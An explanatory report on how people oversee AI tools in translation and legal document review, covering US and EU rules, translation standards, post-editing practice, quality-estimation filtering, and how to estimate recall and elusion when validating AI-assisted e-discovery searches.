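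The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One is translation when the response is legally binding or the interaction directly informs an agency's decision or action. This would cover an asylum seeker's translated statement but not a translated page about office opening hours. Software that a European provider may try to exempt as preparatory is therefore presumed high-impact in the United States when it translates such a statement.

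An agency can rebut the presumption. The list applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, so an agency could argue that its officer relied mainly on the interview and other evidence. It would have to make that determination in writing, notify its chief AI officer and publish a summary. Outsiders could then read the argument and dispute it, which they can't do when an agency decides that a tool is harmless without telling the public.

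Records search, FOIA and redaction do not appear in any of the 15 categories. But Vought says that the list is not exhaustive and that agencies should apply the general definition, which includes effects on privacy. Officers at Customs and Border Protection use software that suggests redactions. If it misses an informant's name and the agency publishes the file, the effect on the informant's privacy is significant. It is harder to tell whether the software's output was a principal basis for the release. An officer who reads each page and decides what to withhold has another basis, but one who approves hundreds of pages unread has only the software's suggestions. Nominal review could therefore make a redaction tool high-impact. Vought does not discuss this case in the memorandum, and an agency might disagree with this reading.

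An agency must follow a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI. It must test the tool before using it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. After that, the agency must monitor performance, with periodic human review where feasible, and train the tool's operators to interpret its output and act on it. It must also offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate, and it can adapt an existing appeals process to do so.

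Vought says only that human oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. This need not mean approval in advance, because the memorandum gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act before anyone could approve it. Redaction rarely involves such an emergency, so the example does little to justify an agency releasing files unread.

Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document these practices, and must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply. Small pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency with a large FOIA backlog might be tempted to use the second ground. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person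 harmed by a mistranslation could not sue an agency merely for ignoring the memorandum.

M-25-21 does not cover state courts, private law firms or private hospitals. A federal health rule on machine translation matters more for the hospitals.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that an organisation define how people and AI systems share the work, set out who is responsible for what, and define, assess and document its oversight processes. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and a companion on generative AI in July 2024. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and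 climate change from the framework, but did not single out the passages on human oversight.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities, records and internal audits that govern an organisation's use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The accompanying guidance suggests using human reviewers who check outputs and have the authority to override them, but organisations choose their controls based on their own risk assessment and explain any they leave out. A translation agency could therefore be certified and still send out some machine translations unread, as long as it had assessed and documented that choice.

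The same committee has also worked on ISO/IEC 42105, which is specifically about human oversight of AI systems and was still a draft in 2025. It is guidance, so the finished version would recommend practices rather than set requirements for certification.

A contract can make these documents binding, for example if a court will only buy translation from a certified supplier. They do not replace the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider is presumed to comply only if it follows European standards that the Commission has formally recognised for that purpose, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

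### How much checking is enough?

The AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric features. Under Article 14(5), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

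None of these texts sets such a number for documents. They don't specify what share of translations someone must compare with the original, how large a sample to check from the discard set, or how many pages a reviewer can sensibly check in an hour. There is a good reason for this, since a rule suited to asylum statements would be too strict for cafeteria menus. But it leaves a large gap, because an agency could appoint a trained officer with full authority to reject redactions, send her 2,000 pages a day, and still produce most of the paperwork in the table below. The ICO's draft criteria apply to each decision but set no number either.

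| Instrument | Trigger | What the person must be able to do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (binding on providers; Annex III uses from 2 December 2027) | Provider intends a listed use and no exemption applies | Understand the system, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override, stop | Technical documentation and instructions that describe the oversight measures |
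| AI Act, Article 26 (binding on deployers from the same date) | Organisation uses such a system | Oversee it with competence, training, authority and support | System logs for at least six months; no record of what the reviewer read |
| OMB M-25-21 (binding on federal agencies now, but creates no public rights) | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects; presumed for some translation | Interpret the output, act on it and manage its risks | Impact assessment with independent review and a signature accepting the risk; public summaries of waivers |
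| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Organisation chooses to follow it | Whatever role the organisation defines | Documented oversight processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary unless a contract requires it) | Organisation adopts it or seeks certification | Whatever its controls specify; the guidance suggests checking and overriding | Risk assessments, records and internal audits, plus an outside audit for a certificate |
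| ISO/IEC 42105 (guidance, still a draft in 2025) | Organisation chooses to follow it | Recommendations only | None |

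## How should a machine translation be reviewed?

To review a machine translation, a person who reads both languages compares it with the original, passage by passage, and corrects whatever doesn't match. Translators call this post-editing. It takes more concentration than tidying up a clumsy draft, because dangerous mistakes often appear in fluent sentences. If an error could injure someone or lose them a court case, a second linguist should also check the corrected text.

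### Comparing the two texts

The reviewer needs the original, the machine translation, and a clear idea of who will read the translation and why. It is sensible to read each passage of the original before its translation, because a reviewer who starts with the translation will expect a particular meaning and may read that meaning into the original.

Suppose a hospital is sending home a Spanish-speaking patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the translation engine turns three English sentences into two Spanish ones.

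| English original | Spanish output | What the Spanish means | Reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not stop taking warfarin unless Dr. Osei tells you to. | No tome warfarina a menos que el Dr. Osei se lo indique. | Do not take warfarin unless Dr. Osei tells you to. | No deje de tomar warfarina a menos que el Dr. Osei se lo indique. |
| Take 2.5 mg every evening. | Tome 2.5 mg todas las noches. | Take 2.5 mg every evening. | None |
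| If you miss a dose, do not double the next one. | (missing) | (missing) | Si olvida una dosis, no duplique la siguiente. |

The first Spanish sentence reverses the instruction because the engine left out the equivalent of "stop". A patient who needs the drug may stop taking it and have a stroke. A Spanish-speaking nurse who read only the Spanish could easily approve the translation, since doctors sometimes tell patients to stop warfarin, for example before an operation. The dose in the next line would look like the amount to take once the doctor allows it.

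A reviewer can catch reversals by checking whether each translated sentence would lead the patient to do the same thing as the original. Small words such as "not", "unless", "until" and "only" need particular care. To catch omissions, the reviewer can match every sentence of the original to its counterpart. This would expose the missing third line here, and would have exposed the missing rescue medication in Seattle. Counting sentences is less reliable, because an engine may legitimately merge two of them.

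The reviewer should check names and numbers in a separate pass, since someone concentrating on meaning can miss a wrong digit. This pass includes doses, units, telephone numbers, case numbers, and left and right. Dates can go wrong even when every digit is correct, because 04/05 means 5 April to most Americans and 4 May to most Spanish speakers. Software can compare the digits in two texts, but it may not detect that "twice a day" has become "every two days".

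Legal terms often have false equivalents in the other language. When an American judge dismisses a case "without prejudice", the plaintiff may bring it again. The Spanish "sin prejuicio" looks right but means "without bias", so lawyers write "sin perjuicio" instead. Some terms have no equivalent in the other legal system, and the reviewer has to add a short explanation. Each term also needs the same translation throughout, or the reader may think that two names for the plaintiff refer to two people.

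Finally, the reviewer reads the whole translation without the original to see whether the patient or litigant could follow it. The reviewer also compares any corrected sentence with the original again, because corrections can introduce new mistakes.

### Post-editing, revision and reading the translation alone

*Translation services* (ISO 18587, 2017) defines two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims for one that is merely comprehensible. The standard sets requirements for full post-editing and covers light post-editing only in an annex.

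Light post-editing suits a lawyer who needs the gist of some foreign emails before deciding which to have translated properly. It doesn't suit the warfarin instructions, where the uncorrected translation was comprehensible but wrong. ISO says that post-editing in general involves checking accuracy, so a careful light post-editor would presumably fix the reversal. But a client who orders this cheaper service should state in the contract that the post-editor must correct every error of meaning and may leave only the style uncorrected.

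Revision brings in a second person. ISO defines it as a "bilingual examination" of the translation against the original for its suitability for the agreed purpose. Another standard, ISO 17100, makes this step compulsory for human translation. In a paraphrase of its requirements, Barros (2017), in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, explains that a translator must have one of the following:

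- a degree in translation, or in linguistic studies that include it;
- another degree and two years of full-time experience;
- five years of full-time experience.

A reviser must meet the same standard and also have experience of translating or revising in the relevant field.

It is less clear whether a machine translation needs two people. DIN, the German standards body, notes in its entry on ISO 17100 that the standard does not cover raw machine output followed by post-editing. Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* reports that experts disagree about whether post-editing counts as revision or as initial translation. If it is revision, the machine is the translator and the post-editor is the reviser, but if it is initial translation, the post-editor is the translator and somebody else still has to revise the work.

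For medical instructions and court papers, the second view seems better, because the post-editor has spent an hour with the machine's wording and may have stopped noticing it. Professional training does not rule out dangerous errors either, since the human translators in the Seattle study made them too. The practical objection is cost, so a reasonable compromise is to pay for a second linguist when an error would be hard to reverse, as with a consent form for surgery or a statement supporting an asylum claim.

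Many organisations have someone read only the translation, which is a weaker check than post-editing or revision. ISO 17100 calls this "review", which it defines as a "monolingual examination", according to EditFast's *Translated Text Polishing Editing and Proofreading Services*. A supplier can therefore truthfully describe a translation as reviewed when nobody has checked it against the original. "Verification" can mislead too, because in ISO 18587 it means that a project manager has confirmed that the work meets the client's specifications. A buyer should ask whether a qualified person compared the entire translation with the original.

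Reading the translation alone is still useful. A pharmacist who reads Spanish might spot an absurd dose that a linguist would accept. But the pharmacist would have no reason to suspect that a sentence was missing, so this reading should come after the comparison with the source text.

Both standards are under revision. Crossley writes in *ISO 18587* that the new version of the post-editing standard will keep the light and full levels, tie the choice between them to the customer's requirements, and add a clause to help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing at all. Crossley expected the new version in October 2026, but according to DIN's *Translation services* (2026), the public could comment on a draft until 11 November 2026. The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output" because, Crossley explains, the group revising the standard wanted a term broad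 enough to include generative AI.

### Labels for the reader

Someone who receives a translation usually can't tell how carefully anyone checked it. ASTM International, an American standards organisation, tried to solve this with two labels in the 2023 edition of its translation standard, F2575. A "Bilingually Reviewed Translation" (BRT) is one that a qualified language professional has compared with the original. *Labels on Translation Output* (Melby, 2024) explains that "Unedited Machine Translation" (UMT) covers everything else, including a machine translation that someone has edited without looking at the original, and even a human translation by an unqualified volunteer.

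By this standard, the Somali page that the nurse approved would still be a UMT. The label's warning is right, but its name is misleading, because the volunteer's work is neither unedited nor a machine translation. Melby suggested reading UMT as "Unreviewed or Missing-qualifications Translation". In *Labels for Translation Output*, Melby (2024) also objected that the labels did not show whether the person who compared the texts was qualified.

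In October 2024 ASTM therefore began work on replacing them with "Professionally Verified Translation" (PVT) and "Un-Verified Translation" (UVT), as proposed in *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2024). ASTM's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025) has since replaced the entire 2023 edition. A court or hospital that requires these labels should name the edition it means and define them in its contract. Leaving "verified" undefined is especially risky, given what ISO means by "verification".

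The labels describe how someone produced a translation, not how accurate it is. An excellent machine translation remains unverified until a professional checks it, and a professional in a hurry may verify a bad one. The label on a patient's translation also has to be in a language she reads, because a patient who needs a Somali translation won't understand an English acronym at the foot of the page. Melby acknowledges that the project has not yet consulted consumers enough.

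### The American health rule

American hospitals don't have a free choice between these forms of review. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including discrimination based on national origin. It applies to organisations that receive federal funds, among others. Under the regulation that implements it, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, these organisations may use machine translation, but paragraph 92.201(c)(3) requires a qualified human translator to review the result in any of three situations:

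1. The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
2. Accuracy is essential.
3. The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Meeting any one of these tests is enough to require a qualified translator. A letter ending someone's health coverage meets the first, even if it is one plain sentence. "Take one tablet a day" meets the second. The third depends on the wording, regardless of the stakes, so a hospital newsletter with a pun in its headline would technically meet it. Discharge instructions will often meet all three. This leaves simple material, such as directions to the car park, which is much like what Spulak accepts for courthouses.

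The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, explained these duties in a letter to the organisations covered. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024) quotes the definition of a qualified translator. This is someone who:

- has demonstrated proficiency in written English and another written language;
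- can translate accurately and impartially, using any necessary specialised vocabulary, without changing, leaving out or adding anything;
- follows generally accepted ethical principles, including confidentiality.

The definition doesn't mention a degree or a certificate, so a bilingual employee may qualify. But HHS warns that it isn't enough for employees to say they are proficient, so a hospital that gives the translation to the first employee who claims to speak Vietnamese has not complied. Someone who speaks a language well may also not write it well, and many bilingual nurses learned their medical vocabulary only in English.

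HHS also recognizes that in an emergency, a translator may not be able to check the text before it is used. The letter's example is an ambulance technician who has to treat someone urgently, with no other language help available. The technician may use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable afterwards.

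This exception is hard to justify for discharge, though hospitals will be tempted to use it when a patient is leaving that afternoon. Patients go home every day, so a hospital can plan for it by keeping translators on call or by having its standard instructions translated in advance. If the standard instructions are already translated, a translator has to check only what staff add for the individual patient and the sentences around it. If a hospital does rely on a later check, someone must be able to reach the patient with a correction, because finding the warfarin error on Thursday doesn't help the patient if the hospital only files the corrected page.

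When no review is required, HHS says that hospitals should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. Its letter carelessly describes texts that don't need review as those that are not critical, for which accuracy is not essential, "or" which contain no complex language. Read literally, this would exempt a plainly worded dosage instruction. But the regulation requires review if any one trigger applies, and it prevails over the letter, which HHS describes as not binding on the public.

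### What changed in 2025 and 2026

As of 20 July 2026, the machine-translation paragraph in the official online code still had the wording HHS quoted in December 2024, but federal policy around it has changed a good deal.

President Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order in March 2025. That July, the Justice Department told federal agencies to reduce multilingual services they considered non-essential, and raised the possibility of later guidance on the responsible use of AI and machine translation. Neither step amended the health regulation. The National Immigration Law Center, an advocacy group, made the broader point in the title of its *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025).

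*Introduction to translation technology*, an undated page on the federal government's digital.gov site, describes machine translation as accurate for simple and routine text but warns that it may struggle with complex or idiomatic language. It adds that post-editing may increase time and cost. The White House memorandum on high-impact AI gives federal agencies firmer instructions.

Enforcement may also weaken because federal agencies have narrowed their use of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Until recently, agencies could use it against a neutral policy that harmed one group more than others, which lawyers call disparate impact. For example, if a hospital ran every language through the same engine without checking, Somali speakers would receive far worse instructions than Spanish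 speakers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026). HHS followed with its own final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses.

The translation requirement belongs to a different set of regulations and doesn't depend on a comparison between groups. A hospital breaches it by giving a patient an unreviewed translation of a consent form, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. But an accused hospital might now argue that the requirement rests on a theory of discrimination that HHS has abandoned, and officials who have abandoned that theory may be slow to open cases. Patients can complain to HHS, but those who can't read the English original are unlikely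 to discover that the translation was wrong.

### How accurate are the drafts, and what do post-editors miss?

When HHS proposed the rule, it wrote that all the studies it had reviewed reported error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. In one of the best-known studies from that period, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira and colleagues tested common discharge phrases in six languages. Google Translate kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of all the translations, but in 94% of those into Spanish and 55% of those into Armenian. One Armenian translation mistranslated "ibuprofen" as an anti-tank missile.

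Engines have since improved, most clearly in Spanish, according to the 2025 and 2026 studies of discharge instructions. But the gap between languages remains. Seattle's engine still made a dangerous error in 92% of Somali passages.

There is now a fair argument for relaxing the health rule for Spanish, since the rule applies no matter how well an engine performs. But even in Spanish, about ten of Seattle's 148 passages contained a dangerous error, and nobody knows in advance which passages those will be. Human translators did equally badly, but that seems a better reason to revise their work than to stop checking the machine's.

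For Somali, by contrast, post-editing may be the wrong method. A reviewer who has to fix a dangerous error in eleven of twelve passages would probably finish sooner by translating from scratch.

A poor draft also leaves more errors in the final text. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, had professional translators correct English-to-Spanish output from machine translation systems of differing quality. The worst system's output needed the most editing and was still the worst after editing. Neural networks have since replaced statistical systems like these, so the size of the effect may well differ today, but one would still expect some effect. Suppose that a Somali draft contains 40 serious errors, a Spanish draft of the same document contains three, and the reviewers catch 90%. The corrected Somali text will still contain four errors,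 more than the Spanish draft had before review.

An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that having a human check everything brings every language up to the same standard. The 90% figure is also too high if reviewers tend to trust fluent machine output, a tendency known as automation bias. Improving the draft, or commissioning a human translation, may do more for a Somali patient than asking the reviewer to be more careful.

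### Sending only the doubtful passages to a person

Comparing every passage takes a lot of work, which quality estimation software is meant to reduce. The software predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. Developers typically train it on translations that people have already scored, and it then scores each new passage. Passages that score below a threshold the organisation chooses go to a post-editor, and the rest go out unread.

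Suppose that a document has 1,000 passages, 50 of them with serious errors. The software sends the 200 lowest-scoring passages to a post-editor, and these include 40 of the 50 errors:

- recall of the quality estimation = 40 / 50 = 80%
- errors that the post-editor corrects, at a catch rate of 90% = 36
- errors left in the document = 10 that nobody saw + 4 that the post-editor missed = 14

A post-editor who read all 1,000 passages with the same care would have left five serious errors. By having only 200 passages read, the organisation cut the reading by 80% but almost tripled the number of serious errors that remained. That might be a worthwhile trade-off for an internal newsletter. If the scores were no better than chance, the 200 passages would contain only about ten of the errors, so more than 40 would remain.

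The scores that Seibold and colleagues tested on radiology reports did not reliably beat chance. Their test was small, and other software might do better on other texts, but a hospital would want evidence from its own documents, in each language separately, before relying on a score.

The most dangerous failures are wrong translations that score highly. "No tome warfarina a menos que el Dr. Osei se lo indique" is fluent and has the right drug, doctor and condition, but it omits the equivalent of "stop", so it means "Do not take warfarin unless Dr. Osei tells you to" instead of "Do not stop taking warfarin unless Dr. Osei tells you to". Software that has learned to associate fluency and matching vocabulary with quality may score it very highly. The translation engine's own confidence rating has the same problem, because it is not necessarily lower when the engine has misinterpreted the original.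 A high score then does harm by keeping the sentence from the only person who could have corrected it.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru and colleagues (2023) tested two aids for physicians deciding whether to show patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Some physicians saw a quality estimation, which is software's prediction of how good a translation is, and it helped them rely on the translations more appropriately. Others saw a back-translation, in which software translates the output back into the original language. This helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which quality estimation missed.

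A back-translation of the warfarin sentence would probably have read "Do not take warfarin unless Dr. Osei tells you to", and a nurse who knows no Spanish would have seen the problem at once, but couldn't have corrected the Spanish. Back-translation can also hide errors. An engine that translates "without prejudice" as "sin prejuicio" may well translate it back as "without prejudice", and the court clerk would see nothing wrong. Back-translation is most useful in an emergency, or for deciding that a page must not go out yet.

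Some software highlights doubtful words for a post-editor, who still reads the whole translation. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professional post-editors in two language pairs. Whether the highlights helped depended on the language, the subject of the text and how fast the editor worked. Highlights based on human corrections performed only slightly differently from automatic ones, so more accurate software might not help post-editors much.

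An organisation that filters by score can reduce the danger by sending a post-editor every passage that contains a dose, a deadline, a negation or a legal term, and everything in languages where the engine is weak, regardless of score. In medical instructions, so many passages would qualify that few could be skipped. Filtering also removes context, because a post-editor who sees only passage 312 can't tell that the engine used another word for the same drug in passage 40.

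The American health rule probably does not allow filtering for the texts it covers. It requires a qualified human translator to review "the translation", and a translator who has seen only a fifth of a consent form has not reviewed its translation, even if software examined the rest.

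## How can an AI search be checked when nobody reads what it left out?

A lawyer checking an AI search has to estimate what it missed, by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded and scaling up from the number of relevant ones in the sample. Checking a translation is different because a translator who compares the two texts has every mistranslation in front of her, even if she overlooks some.

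The result is easy to misread because a discard set that is 99% irrelevant can still hold most of the relevant documents in the collection. The set also excludes documents that a human reviewer opened and wrongly rejected. In lawsuits, the side receiving the documents can't draw the sample itself, and in June 2026 a federal court refused to make LinkedIn give its opponents such estimates.

### Training the software or instructing it

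*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, describes the main forms of technology-assisted review. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. That affiliation matters more for their opinions of the newest tools than for their account of how the tools work.

In the oldest form, known as TAR 1, lawyers train a classifier before anyone relies on it:

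1. Lawyers who know the case label a training set of documents as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software finds patterns of language that distinguish the two groups, and predicts a label for every other document.
3. The lawyers label a separate random selection, the control set, from which the software does not learn. They compare their labels with its predictions.
4. If the two don't match well enough, the lawyers label more training documents and test again.
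5. Once more training stops helping, the software scores the whole collection and the lawyers choose a cut-off. People read the documents above it, and the rest become the discard set.

A lower cut-off raises recall but tends to reduce precision. If the lawyers keep using the control set to decide whether to continue training, it is no longer a fair test, and they need a fresh random sample at the end.

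In TAR 2, or continuous learning, the software learns from each decision reviewers make, without a separate training stage, and keeps moving the highest-scoring unread documents to the front of the queue. The lawyers stop when the queue yields few relevant documents. This can miss an entire group of relevant documents that score poorly throughout because they resemble nothing the reviewers have found. Suppose that lawyers investigating price-fixing find hundreds of emails about "market stability", while emails from two executives who always called their meetings "the golf trip" stay at the bottom of the ranking. Good tools therefore mix some random documents into the queue, and Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to sample the low-ranked documents from time to time.

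Generative AI replaces the labelled examples with written instructions. A lawyer writes a prompt describing what counts as relevant, much like the guidance a firm gives new reviewers. The prompt might include emails in which employees discuss prices with a competitor but exclude published price lists. A language model then classifies each document, quotes the passages it relied on and gives a reason.

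Lawyers first try the prompt on a small, varied group of documents and rewrite it where the model misinterprets it. They then test it on a random sample, typically about 1,000 documents, that people have labelled without seeing the model's answers. Whoever writes the prompt shouldn't see this sample, because they could tailor the prompt to it. If the results are good enough, the lawyers run the prompt on the entire collection. They may have to repeat the test if the prompt, the model or the collection later changes.

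By testing the prompt first, the lawyers can discover a bad one before paying for a full review. The model's stated reasons also help them see what the model got wrong. But Ahmadia and colleagues warn that these reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and may make reviewers trust it too much. Reviewers also can't tell whether a sensible-looking reason for rejecting a document is correct unless someone opens the document.

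Generative AI, the newest form, also reduces how much people read. In a typical TAR 2 review, a person has read almost every document that goes to the other side. With generative AI, the model's classification can be final for both the documents it accepts and those it rejects, and people may read only samples of each. Checking the review then depends much more on those samples.

### Estimating what the search missed

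Suppose a company searches 100,000 documents. The software returns 10,000, and lawyers read them all and find that 8,000 are relevant. The 90,000 documents the software didn't return form the discard set. The lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 of these and find 15 relevant documents.

- elusion = 15 / 1,500 = 1%
- estimated relevant documents missed = 1% of 90,000 = 900
- estimated recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 900) = about 90%

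Another random sample might have contained ten relevant documents or twenty, so the lawyers should also report a range. With 15 found in 1,500, the 95% range for elusion is about 0.56% to 1.65%. That means roughly 500 to 1,480 missed documents, and recall of 84% to 94%. A 95% range means that if the lawyers repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the ranges they calculated would contain the true figure.

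Now suppose that the lawyers had found only 100 relevant documents among the 10,000 that the software returned, and that the sample of the discard set gave exactly the same result:

- elusion = 1%
- estimated relevant documents missed = 900
- estimated recall = 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%

This search missed nine out of ten relevant documents, although its elusion is the same as before. Subtracting elusion from 100% doesn't give recall, because recall is a share of all relevant documents and elusion is a share of the discarded ones. The 95% range for recall here is about 6% to 17%, so sampling error can't explain the poor result.

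Litigants disagree about whether to use recall or elusion, and according to Sidley, the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) asked the court to decide. In July 2026 the court in *James v. Cerebras Systems* entered an agreed protocol that, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), sets maximum elusion at 3% and requires sampling of the discard set at a 95% confidence level. ("ESI" means electronically stored information.) A limit on elusion alone is a weak safeguard. In the first example above, elusion of 3% would mean 2,700 missed documents and recall of 75%. In a collection where only 2% of the documents are relevant, software that discarded everything would pass with elusion of 2% and recall of zero. The Cerebras protocol also requires logs of how the lawyers changed their prompts, so the parties aren't relying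 on the limit alone, but they would still need to convert elusion into recall.

A search can miss many relevant documents even when a sample of its discard set contains none. Under the statistical "rule of three", a sample of *n* documents with no relevant ones shows with 95% confidence that elusion, the relevant share of the discard set, is below about 3/*n*. For a sample of 300 that limit is 1%, so the search could still have missed nearly 900 relevant documents in a discard set of 90,000.

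People can also measure recall directly by sampling the entire collection, but this takes far more reading when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall within plus or minus five percentage points takes a sample with 385 *relevant* documents. Lawyers often repeat the figure of 385 without that condition. In the first example, where about 9% of the collection is relevant, the lawyers would have to read about 4,300 documents to find 385 relevant ones. In the second, where 1% is relevant, they would have to read about 38,500.

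Even a large sample may leave considerable doubt about recall. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 500,000 documents contains an estimated 10,000 relevant ones. Lawyers read 1,500 documents from the discard set and find ten relevant ones, which gives an estimated recall of 67%, with a range of 41% to 83%. The range is still somewhat too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 10,000 were exact, when that figure was estimated from an earlier sample. A company that reported only the 67% would be hiding this uncertainty.

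### Mistakes that the discard set doesn't contain

The calculation in the first example assumed that the lawyers judged all 10,000 returned documents correctly. In a TAR 2 review, people do much of the rejecting themselves, and a document that a reviewer wrongly marked irrelevant isn't in the unread pile that the sample comes from. The software may also learn from the mistake and give similar documents lower scores.

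*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows how large the effect can be. Its author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several of the lawsuits that depended on this question. He imagines a collection of five million documents divided into three groups, or strata, with people checking a sample from each.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
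|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Someone who sampled only the unread documents would accept the reviewers' count of 250,000 relevant documents, add the estimated 80,000 missed, and calculate recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Recall calculated from the full table is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Most of the missing documents were ones that reviewers had read and rejected. Forrest chose numbers that produce a large gap, with reviewers wrongly rejecting 40% of the documents in the middle group, but a gap exists whenever reviewers make mistakes that the sample doesn't cover.

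Sampling each group separately is called stratified validation. Maura Grossman, whose TAR research Facciola praised, prescribed it in 2018 as the court's special master in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust case. It lets lawyers check most closely where they expect mistakes to matter most. Ahmadia and colleagues usually prefer one simple random sample of the whole collection, which is easier to explain and catches reviewers' mistakes. In their example, 1,600 documents drawn from a million include 400 relevant ones, of which the review had found 350, so recall is 87.5%, plus or minus about three points. Either method is better than sampling only the discard set. Stratified samples make more sense when relevant documents are scarce.

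The people who check the sample should also work blind, without knowing how the software or the earlier reviewers classified each document. A lawyer who knows that every document in her queue comes from the discard set expects them all to be irrelevant, and may skim. She also has an incentive to overlook relevant documents, since each one she finds is bad for her client. In the first example, overlooking five of the 15 relevant documents would make the search look better, lowering elusion to 0.67% and raising estimated recall from 90% to 93%. If the queue mixes accepted and rejected documents, she has to judge each one by its content.

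Ahmadia and colleagues then recommend a second pass in which the checkers see where they disagreed with the original decision and may change their minds. This catches honest mistakes, but it also reintroduces bias, because most people would rather reconsider one document than announce that a review failed. The checkers should therefore log every change. If nearly all the changes favour the software, the blind first-pass result is probably the better estimate.

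### What the studies of reviewers and software measured

Lawyers once treated a person reading every document as the standard that software had to match, but early experiments undermined this. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced lawyers using keyword searches believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents but found about 20%. They also cite Grossman and Gordon Cormack's 2011 finding that human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of relevant documents. Those studies helped to win acceptance for technology-assisted review (TAR), but courts now deal with different software, so the studies provide little evidence of how well a prompted language model works.

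Qualified reviewers disagree about borderline documents, so the number counted as relevant depends partly on who reviews them. In the first example, a lawyer with a narrower idea of relevance might have counted 12 relevant documents in the sample instead of 15, which would have raised estimated recall to 92%. A colleague with a broader idea might have counted 20, which would have lowered it to 87%. The statistical range of 84% to 94% accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for such disagreements.

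In a 2024 comparison, Grossman, Cormack and three others tested what happens when lawyers rely on elusion alone. According to ACEDS, they used 169,000 documents from a real matter and estimated each review's recall twice, first with stratified samples and then with a commercial platform's elusion test. ACEDS lists five results in which the elusion test gave a much higher recall estimate than the stratified samples did.

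| Recall from stratified samples | Recall from elusion test |
|---|---|
| 65% | 94% |
| 69% | 89% |
| 24% | 40% |
| 42% | 67% |
| 55% | 91% |

In the last case, lawyers would have reported excellent recall for a review that missed almost half the relevant documents. A critic of elusion testing chose these examples, so they don't show the typical size of the error. Grossman had also prescribed stratified sampling six years earlier. But one would expect an elusion test to overstate recall, because it counts every document that reviewers marked relevant as a correct decision.

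Evidence about generative AI is newer and mostly comes from people with a stake in it. In a study Relativity published in 2024, its own system found 96% of the relevant documents and human reviewers found about 55%. In 2026, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested the company's aiR for Review in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They worked with a client and an e-discovery vendor to choose 1,600 documents from one of the client's past legal matters, and compared the tool's decisions with those of human reviewers. Overall recall was 89% and precision 85%, though the results varied by type of document.

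In a collection with 1,000 relevant documents, that performance would mean finding 890 of them and also returning about 157 irrelevant ones. This is good by the standards of the older studies. The tool was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue, and its accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue. The test covered a single client's matter, so it can't show how the tool would handle a different dispute. The tool was compared with human coding, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been the reviewers', and some relevant documents that both missed may not have counted against it.

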